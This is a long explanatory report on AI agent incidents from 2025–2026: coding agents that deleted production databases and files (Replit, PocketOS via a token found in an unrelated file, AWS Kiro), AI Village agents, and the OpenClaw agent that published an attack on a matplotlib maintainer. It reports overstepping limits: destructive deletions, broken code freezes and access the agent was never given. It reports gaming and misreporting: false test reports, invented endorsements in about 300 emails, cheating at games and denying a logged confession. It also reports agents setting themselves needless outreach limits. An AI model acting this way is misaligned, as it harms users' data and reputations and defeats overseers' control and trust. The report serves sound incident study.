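Replit's rules are now much stricter than they were in July 2025. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, an ordinary program, not a language model, applies any changes to the database's structure. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. Under these rules, the same "db:push" command would run on the development database, so Lemkin would have lost test data instead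 of live data.

Users can still approve a harmful change. For example, if someone renames a column but doesn't confirm the renaming when the system asks, the column's data is lost. The protection also took time to reach every app. Some copied apps kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

Lemkin welcomed the changes but didn't think they solved the problem of enforcing a code freeze. On 20 July he wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken his latest freeze within seconds. In its account, SaaStr accepts that a planning mode would have let him keep asking questions safely, but doubts that this amounts to a true freeze and considers the lack of one a problem on all such platforms.

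He has a point about the code. Planning mode keeps the agent from changing anything, but once the user switches it back to building, the agent can again edit parts of the project that the user wanted left alone. A team that freezes a release usually wants other work to continue. But the live app and its data stay frozen by default if the agent can't write to the production database and nothing goes live until the user publishes it. That protection is the main purpose of a freeze, and Replit's users did not have it when Lemkin lost his records.

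### The agent or the access

Many engineers saw the incident as a familiar mistake. Rebholz writes that basic good practice would have prevented it, since developers don't work directly on live data. On this view, a typing error or a bad script would eventually have exposed the same fault. The Stack is harsher, calling the affair a storm in a "vibe-coded teacup". It says the production system was a quickly built pet project and the user hadn't read the manual. heise online also calls the system a demo app, though one that held real data.

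The opposing view is that the agent failed at something basic. It was told explicitly and repeatedly to change nothing, and it changed what Lemkin most wanted to protect. A script has no instructions to disobey, and a human contractor who had heard the order that often would very probably have asked first. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that generative AI isn't a reliable programming partner and that the weakness affects all models and companies. Models have improved enormously since mid-2025. But the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall said in the same article that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone, which applies however good the model is, and recommended the controls that professional developers already use.

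The two views mostly explain different parts of the incident. Shared access explains why a single command could destroy live records, and the agent's disobedience explains why it ran that command during a freeze. The same disobedience would have done little damage if the databases had been separate. A more obedient agent would have spared the records that night, but a later mistake could still have deleted them while the database was shared. Access therefore mattered more to the size of the loss, and Replit was responsible for that access. Better access control would not have stopped the false test reports, though, because the agent could write them without access to live data.

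Lemkin also had reason by 17 July to expect another unauthorised change, though not the loss of every record, because the agent had overwritten his database without asking on 13 July and had broken earlier freezes. But short of abandoning the platform, he could only give the same model more instructions, which it could also fail to follow.

Separate databases protect live records only if the agent has no other way to reach them and the set-up correctly identifies which system is live. Fortune (2026) reports a later case where the second condition failed. A set-up mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to erase an engineer's production system.

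## Coding agents that destroyed data in 2026

Replit separated test databases from live ones after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's records in July 2025, and models became much better at writing software over the following year. Agents running on newer models still destroyed live data on other platforms and on people's own computers. The best-documented case is from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

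### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X about 30 hours after the deletion, while his data was still missing. After the data was recovered, Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's side. Both men had something to defend, but they quote the same command and agree on most of what led up to it.

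The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April it was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It found credentials that did not match and, without reporting this, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

To do that, the agent needed a Railway token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a one-line request to Railway, and Railway took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

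This is a clearer case of overreach than the Replit deletion because Crane's agent obtained access that nobody had given it for this task. Lemkin's agent already had access to the live database as part of its job.

The agent's reason for deleting the production volume is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Like the Replit agent's account of its "panic", this is weak evidence because it was written afterwards. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says where the agent got the volume's ID. If staging and production shared one volume, PocketOS had much the same fault as Replit's single database. If they had separate volumes, the agent looked up or copied the wrong ID. A log of the session should show which of these happened.

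Crane treats the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had "violated every principle", as proof that it broke its safety rules. However, only one of the two rules the agent quoted, an order never to guess, directly covered what it did. The longer rule forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's saved code history, and was written with a different kind of accident in mind. The agent's request to delete a disk at a cloud company was not a git command, though a careful engineer would have seen that the same caution applied.

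### How much the token allowed

Crane complains that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens, so every token gives full control. According to Abdelwahab, customers could restrict a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but the token in this case covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access, so Crane was right that nothing had warned him.

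A narrower token might not have saved the database. The ordinary types limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would presumably have failed to delete a production volume. But a token for managing the live service's domains needs access to that service, so it might also have been able to delete the service's disk. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by operation, which would prevent a token meant for managing domains from deleting a disk.

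Later retellings misstate these details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud, but in both first-hand accounts the command goes to Railway. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, but another company makes Cursor.

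### Backups that looked lost

Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Crane believed his newest usable copy was three months old, and he restored the service from that. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were missing from the restored database, but they were still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

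Crane wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", but Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, even for customers who have set up none of their own. The agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Mallett puts the outage at 30 hours and the recovery at two days after the deletion.

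Much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought the ticket was already being handled, Railway's Sarah Bedell told TechRepublic for its article *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume. In a Railway help thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data from inside a live database asked for the same rescue. According to the reply, the two cases were very different because Railway keeps safeguards for deleted volumes. If Crane's agent had emptied the tables with a database command, the disaster backups might not have helped him.

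Railway's main fix was to delay deletions requested by programs. These had taken effect at once, while someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. That would catch some mistakes earlier but interrupt automatic scripts that rely on Railway acting without a person present. A delay doesn't interrupt those scripts and works even if no one foresaw the particular mistake, but someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes, would have met that deadline.

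Railway's post is less convincing where it advertises the company's own tools for agents. Railway says an agent cannot go rogue through one of them because the tool offers only a fixed set of actions, but that depends on which actions are in the set.

### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database behind a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* for the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking some of the site's pages and had given the agent direct access to the live database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

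The agent was using Prisma, a program that manages how a database is laid out. One of Prisma's commands needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy it can wipe and rebuild while comparing layouts. The agent gave the command the address of the live database, so Prisma cleared that database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date set of instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews, and two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer could recover most of the rest from other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site.

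Antipov says that the agent mistook the live system for a temporary one. It may instead have known the database was live but not known that Prisma wipes the database at whatever address it receives in that position. A clear label on the live database would help prevent the first mistake but not the second. What the model wrote just before running the command might show which mistake it made.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

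The September case also comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer was using Anthropic's Claude Code, but the accounts don't name the model. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and most of the work went well.

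*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to refresh a test copy of a project. The existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project.

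The agent had ordinary access to the developer's disk. The deletion also damaged the code's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable, but Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

Antipov recommends checking deletion commands before they run. This is good advice, but it could easily have failed here. A junction gives each live file a path that appears to be inside the test copy, so a list of the files to be deleted might have looked reasonable. A backup on another machine would have been more reliable protection.

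In both Reddit cases the agent reported the damage without being asked. The July agent wrote that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame, and the September agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Both were more forthcoming than the Replit agent, which at first said only that "something happened". Their reports also go against Abdelwahab's remark that agents tend to carry on after a mistake. Two users' posts are not enough evidence that newer models are more honest about accidents. If they are, that helps with recovery but does not prevent the loss.

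### The television season that AI probably didn't delete

In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware covered the story in English in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

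The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a season of a Swedish reality TV show and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The earlier claim that an AI agent had deleted the season came from unnamed sources, as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) makes clear. Before the investigation, Euronews had phrased its 14 October headline as a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The raw footage survives, and editors are cutting the season again for 2027.

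TV4 has not shown the evidence for its finding of human error, but a named executive citing an investigation is a better source than unnamed people in one newspaper, and the explanation doesn't flatter the company. No account identifies a model, a task or a command. The edit was lost, but the incident doesn't belong in a list of agent failures unless more evidence emerges.

The first version of the story was what people expected to hear after PocketOS, and it was hard to correct. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) puts TV4's explanation directly under the headline but still tells the story as another case of an agent deleting data.

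### Amazon and the Kiro agent

Accounts of an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) agree that an AI tool was involved but disagree about whether that matters. In February 2026 the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, reported that a system used by AWS customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

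Amazon replied that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the interruption affected only one service in one region, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon told The Decoder, for *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that the region was in mainland China.

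Despite their conflicting tone, Amazon and the Financial Times' sources agree on why Kiro was able to delete the environment. Amazon's published reply does not deny that Kiro chose to do so. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

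Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This seems consistent with its claim of user error, since a company that blames access would be expected to tighten it, though The Decoder sees a tension between the two. It is unclear whether a competent engineer with the same permissions would also have deleted the environment. They might have, because rebuilding from scratch is a normal repair in cloud computing. Amazon's internal review could settle this, but the company has not published it.

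AWS employees also told the Financial Times that a second, earlier outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the paper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implied that something had happened. It later called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false".

### From an obstacle to a deletion

PocketOS and the September case follow a similar sequence. The agent meets an obstacle and decides to clear something away. It is wrong about which system the deletion will reach, it has more access than the task needs, and the deletion takes effect at once. The other two cases fit less completely:

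| Case | Obstacle | Mistake about the system | Access | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Credentials that didn't match | Assumed only staging was affected, by its own later account | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Full, according to Railway |
| Website database, July 2026 | None reported | Gave the live database as a disposable one | Direct control of the live database | Partial from backups |
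| Project files, September 2026 | Script couldn't refresh the test copy | Treated links to live folders as part of the copy | The developer's disk | Code history reported lost |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | An issue the sources don't describe | Not public | An engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Service back after 13 hours |

Deleting and rebuilding is often the quickest way to repair a test system, and it is harmless there. At PocketOS and in the September case, the agent's plan would have been reasonable if the agent had been right about where it was working. A written instruction to be careful with production data has little effect on an agent that doesn't think it is touching any.

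The sequence describes how losses happen, but it can't show how often an obstacle leads to one. Nobody writes about deletions that are easy to undo, or about the times an agent deletes only an old test copy. More people also used agents in 2026 than in 2025, so the number of reports could rise even if the risk per task fell. The reports show that better models did not end the problem, but they don't show whether it became rarer.

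Users of other companies' agents have reported similar losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes losing about 240 GB to Codex running GPT-5.4. This user had redirected personal folders to another drive, which, like the junctions, makes it harder to tell where files are. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum, a user reports that the company's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive. Both reports are single users' accounts. Further losses with Claude include a home directory that Opus 5 mistook for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

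In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after the law professor William Baude asked it to renumber some pages (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

The destruction took nine seconds at PocketOS, 103 seconds for the project files, and about ten minutes for the July database. The accounts don't include how long the agents had been working before that. The September agent sent its warning after its script had finished, so a developer watching the screen could have done little in response.

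## The AI Village: agents given open-ended goals for months

Since April 2025, AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI systems can do, has run a group of agents on weekdays in the AI Village and given them goals such as raising money for charity. Anyone can watch the agents live or read their past messages, notes and summaries of their reasoning. This record is much fuller than most accounts of agents that destroyed data, which start shortly before the loss and include little about the preceding hours of work.

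Each model has its own computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a shared group chat. A goal usually lasts between one and four weeks. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models worked on 16 goals between April and December of that year. The Village opened with four agents working two hours a day. By late August 2026 it had 27 agents, plus 11 in a side village where people can talk to them, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which compares the Village with a security incident at OpenAI. The working day had grown to eight hours. In November the agents were taking a census of the world's AI agents.

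The staff rarely step in. According to AI Village's blog, they send one message to start a goal and perhaps one to four more each week. Visitors could also write in the chat until the staff closed it to them in the summer of 2025.

Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes the agents' memory in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, such as clicks or chat messages, an agent decides what to add to its notes. When the notes get too long, the agent summarises them and continues with the summary. The prompt for each new session includes those notes, the goal and the recent chat. Kozobarich finds that this process preserves conclusions better than the doubts that came with them.

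Language models write the summaries in the Village's public timeline, and these can be wrong. For example, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* says that Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product in a sales contest, although the model sold four. Staff accounts are a better source where they exist.

### The 93 contacts

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. While searching for a venue, OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and a phone. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, when the agents moved on to invitations, o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the story.

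All four agents then spent four days searching for the contact list, although several people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Tekofsky estimates that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, which was about all the time they had in those four days at two hours a day. The event still took place, and 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June.

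In the made-up example earlier, a single agent invented the cola order and could have checked its sent mail. In the Village, each agent saved the list to its own notes and could then find three colleagues who also remembered it. This looked like independent confirmation, but every copy came from o3. Adam Binksmith, who directs the Village, gave the agents a similar explanation for some "lost" responses to their sign-up form. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), he said that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses and the rest had recorded them.

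Tekofsky suggests in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3's inventions began as placeholders. When o3 couldn't find a piece of data, it made up a plausible value, and the fact that the value was made up could get lost when o3 later condensed its notes. The staff looked for this habit in agents with fresh notes. When asked to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. When asked to build a personal website, it made one about a fictional person called Alex Doe. The other models did not do this, though Tekofsky gives no counts. The staff removed o3 from the Village after months of false information.

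### A plea from a "trapped" agent

The next contest began on 26 June 2025. Each agent had to open an online shop, and the one with the most profit would win. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Printful, a service that prints designs on T-shirts to order. Soon buttons weren't responding, the wrong program kept opening, and the agent's files seemed to disappear. Gemini blamed all of this on bugs, and on 9 July it published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". It had already emailed the help desk but ignored the reply.

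The staff stepped in the next day and found that Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places. It was misusing a tool that gives the position of an item on the screen. They restarted its computer and talked the problem through with it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro later described two weeks of cascading system failures in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The staff say in added notes that most of these were Gemini's own mistakes, though its terminal did have a real fault at one point. They also say that its shop was open 13 days before the contest ended and that it uploaded its T-shirt with five days left. So the shop had been open for about a week when Gemini announced that it was trapped, and the T-shirt went up around the time of the intervention. Gemini finished last with four orders and a profit of $22, against $126 for Claude Opus 4.

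Gemini's notes probably helped sustain its belief that the system was buggy. If a click produces no result, the agent sees the same screen whether the button is broken or the click missed. Gemini recorded these failures as system errors, so each session would have started with a longer list of bugs in its prompt. Tekofsky suspects that recording them this way led Gemini to expect another system error the next time. The terminal fault was real, which probably made the list more convincing.

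Gemini relapsed in 2026, writing a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" which claimed that an intelligent adversary was operating through its system. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the staff asked the other agents to help on 22 June. The agents persuaded Gemini to run two simple checks before it touched its firewall: fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the turnaround took nine minutes and that the correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later. Gemini also went back to working on the goals it was given, but it kept misclicking and calling the results bugs.

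On that evidence, the notes sustained the story of an adversary, while the misclicks and the habit of blaming the computer came from something else, most likely the model itself. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because Gemini had just heard from about fifteen other agents and its notes may still have contained older complaints about bugs. The recovery also may not have lasted, since AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a machine-written profile from November 2026, says that the retraction did not hold for long and that the agent still blames its tools before checking.

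### One copy of each model

The Village runs a single instance of each model, with one continuous history. Tekofsky lists this among the project's limitations and asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The one Gemini 2.5 Pro in the public record came to believe it was trapped, but we can't tell from that whether nine in ten copies would do the same or only one in ten. Runs of the same model in the simulated vending business varied widely, so a single history can easily be misleading.

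*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, February 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro, a second Gemini model in the Village, also treated its surroundings as hostile, although it had its own computer and its own notes. When Binksmith told the agents that most of their "bugs" were their own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. The volunteer couldn't, and Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs itself, without mentioning Binksmith.

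The two Gemini agents read the same chat, so they are not independent evidence that training caused their shared habit of reporting bugs. One may have influenced the other. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents, which usually trusted their computers, come to believe in the bugs after reading the Geminis' technical-sounding reports. Some of these Claude agents stopped attempting tasks they could have done.

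Researchers could test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints of being trapped came from the model or from its notes. They would start several copies with empty notes, each in its own village, and several more with the notes from July 2025. If only the copies with the old notes complained, the notes would be the cause. The staff did something like the first half of this test when they gave o3 fresh notes, so the claim that o3 habitually invents placeholders is one of the better supported about any model in the Village.

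### About 300 emails

In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and the four Claude agents began emailing charities about it. Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, answered, and Tekofsky describes both of its replies as explicit rejections.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that this counted as "social proof", and Kozobarich reports that the claim went into memory as an essential part of every future pitch. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer had found the tool valuable, then that it had adopted the tool, and then that it had used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Opus 4.1 put Sonnet's claim of social proof in its emails,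 although its notes also contained the rejection it had received.

For their next goal, the agents had to make a popular daily puzzle game, and the Claudes wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Most of the agents started out accurate but began to invent things after five to ten emails, including teachers who used the game in class and testimonials from players who didn't exist. Nobody had supplied a false endorsement this time, which suggests that the one bad note wasn't the only cause of the earlier false claims. The agents may have built on their own earlier pitches, making each a little stronger than the last, or they may have run out of true things to say. Writing every email from a fresh prompt would help to tell these explanations apart. Neither explains why Sonnet 4.5 claimed from the start to have followed one video channel "for years".

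Over about two weeks, the Claudes tried to send roughly 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. They had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The staff later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in the same period, all truthful, and Tekofsky half-seriously calls it the most honest agent in the Village. GPT-5 also sent seven, but included some invented endorsements. The Claudes started to drift from the truth at around their seventh email, so Gemini may simply have stopped too early to do the same.

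### Sixty-four cases in 109,000

In the same November 2025 article, Tekofsky wrote that the staff had not noticed any agent state an intention to lie and then do it. The project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in every 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did. For instance, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken. Some of the 64 cases may date from after the article, but people who follow the agents every day could easily overlook something that rare.

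The count covers stated intent to fabricate, which is not quite the same as intent to deceive. An agent that decides to make up a link for now and replace it later seems to count. Some of the 64 may therefore be closer to o3's placeholders than to lies.

The count also misses false statements when the agent's reasoning declares no intent to lie or exaggerate. Tekofsky found no such declaration behind the Claudes' emails, so hundreds of false statements to charities and journalists could add nothing to the total. When Sonnet 3.7 made up audience figures for the puzzle game, its reasoning mentioned only the need for growth metrics "to demonstrate relevance". One in 1,700 is also not a rate of lying per opportunity, because much of what an agent does is clicking and scrolling, which gives it nothing to lie about.

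The reviewers were also reading summaries, not the original reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model writes the Geminis' summaries and changes the tone. In one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to call two rival agents "smug bastards" while congratulating the successful agents in the chat. Either the agent was hiding its resentment or the summariser made it up. A summariser could add or drop a sentence about fabrication just as easily. The model developers could check this by comparing a sample of the summaries with the original reasoning.

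### Newer models, different trouble

Several of the failures from early 2025 had disappeared by the end of that year. Tekofsky reports that, unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not invent resources or abandon its goals for spreadsheets. Some early agents thought they were human, as Anthropic's shop agent had, whereas later ones more often assumed they were in a test. Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks without expressing distress. This seems somewhat at odds with the embattled agent that Kozobarich and Horwitz describe, but an agent can treat a website as an enemy and still keep working with it. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Sonnet 3.7.

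More capable agents did not always get better results. In 2025 the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity. When newer models repeated the fundraiser in 2026, they raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since visitors could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they did most of their promotion to other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 no longer fell idle or repeated itself, as two earlier OpenAI models had, but instead filled the time by searching the Village's history over and over.

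The repeat fundraiser also gave unusually direct evidence of how condensing notes can create a false belief. Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed that agents on a social site were repeating themselves, and it listed the threads to avoid. When it condensed its notes, it changed the list into a warning that those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". The staff had both versions, so they could see that the rewriting had introduced the alarming claim.

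False beliefs still spread through the group. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a March 2026 exercise in which 12 agents built a video game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. Deceiving the others was part of the rules, so it doesn't count as misbehaviour. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sabotaged the game undetected, each on its second attempt. Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to play the saboteur because it might lose its place on the team.

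DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. It converted the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code into a string of Es and Gs and found the word "EGG". Every other agent went along with the accusation, and they voted GPT-5 out, though it was never a saboteur. The string Kozobarich gives has 14 letters. A random string of 14 equally likely Es and Gs contains "EGG" about 90% of the time, so finding the word was close to no evidence of sabotage.

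On another occasion in the game, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 showed the log with the time of the message. Sonnet kept denying it, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The rules encouraged suspicion, so the false accusation might not have happened in ordinary work. The denial is more worrying, because the agents could see the log and a confident colleague still persuaded them to disbelieve it.

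Agents have also continued to fabricate information and cheat. According to a machine-written summary on AI Digest, Gemini 3.5 Flash invented staff members and an unauthorised hire in July 2026 while assisting another agent that was playing a bookshop owner. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that o3 cheated at a personality test in 2025 and GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026.

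The newest models, by contrast, have been too cautious about outreach. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have set themselves stricter limits on contacting people than their instructions require. One filled its notes with rules against messaging or bothering anyone, even though its goal at the time was to contact other AI agents.

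## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, February 2026

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He gave the first account of the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and three more posts followed as new evidence came in.

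The attack appeared on the agent's own public website. It is unclear whether a person told the agent to write it. The anonymous operator who set up the agent denies this but has not published any logs of their conversations with it.

### A speed-up for beginners

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes its three parts: a set of prompt files, a connector to tools such as email, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule.

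On 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves its opening message. The agent offered to replace a slow function in a few places where the change was safe, and cited benchmarks in which the replacement took 24% or 36% less time. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib had reserved the task for human newcomers. Matplotlib also requires a person who understands the change to be involved in any new code.

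Shambaugh later explained that he had found the speed-up himself. He had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could learn by writing the code. The maintainers eventually decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched his record and found that he had made the same kind of improvement himself. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), complains that matplotlib accepted Shambaugh's 25% speed-up and rejected the agent's 36% one. The 36% figure came from the benchmarks in Shambaugh's write-up of the task.

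The agent published the attack without first making a threat, so it is better described as public shaming than as a step towards blackmail, which is how Shambaugh discusses it. The attack persuaded some readers, and he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica covered the incident in an article containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It later withdrew the article.

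### "You respond, dont ask me"

The operator came forward about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. They wanted an "autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies. The operator didn't say in the statement which model wrote the attack.

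The operator had the agent set its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. They also told it to blog often, reflect on improvements and document its GitHub interactions, which included those with matplotlib's developers. The agent could therefore write about the rejection without a new instruction, but this doesn't explain why it made the post a personal attack.

The operator described their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Even if nobody suggested the attack, telling the agent not to bring these comments to a person removed an obvious chance to prevent it.

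The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but between those two denials writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". As written, this line contradicts the rest of the denial, though the context strongly suggests a missing "not".

GitHub's activity data gives some independent support for the claim that the agent worked alone for long periods. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that stretch.

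The operator then left the agent running for six days and did not explain why. The account went quiet only around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The operator may not have asked for the attack or foreseen it, but they were slow to act once they knew, so it is doubtful that they would have stopped it given the chance. The attack may therefore not count as fully unexpected.

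### The character file

An OpenClaw agent's personality and values come from a file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads this file at the start of every session. Its contents can therefore stay in effect longer than a remark made in conversation, as can the standing instructions in the Replit project's replit.md.

Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an "asshole" or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The attack arguably broke the first part of that rule. In its public profile, *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent describes itself with similar confidence, as a programmer with "profound expertise" in five languages.

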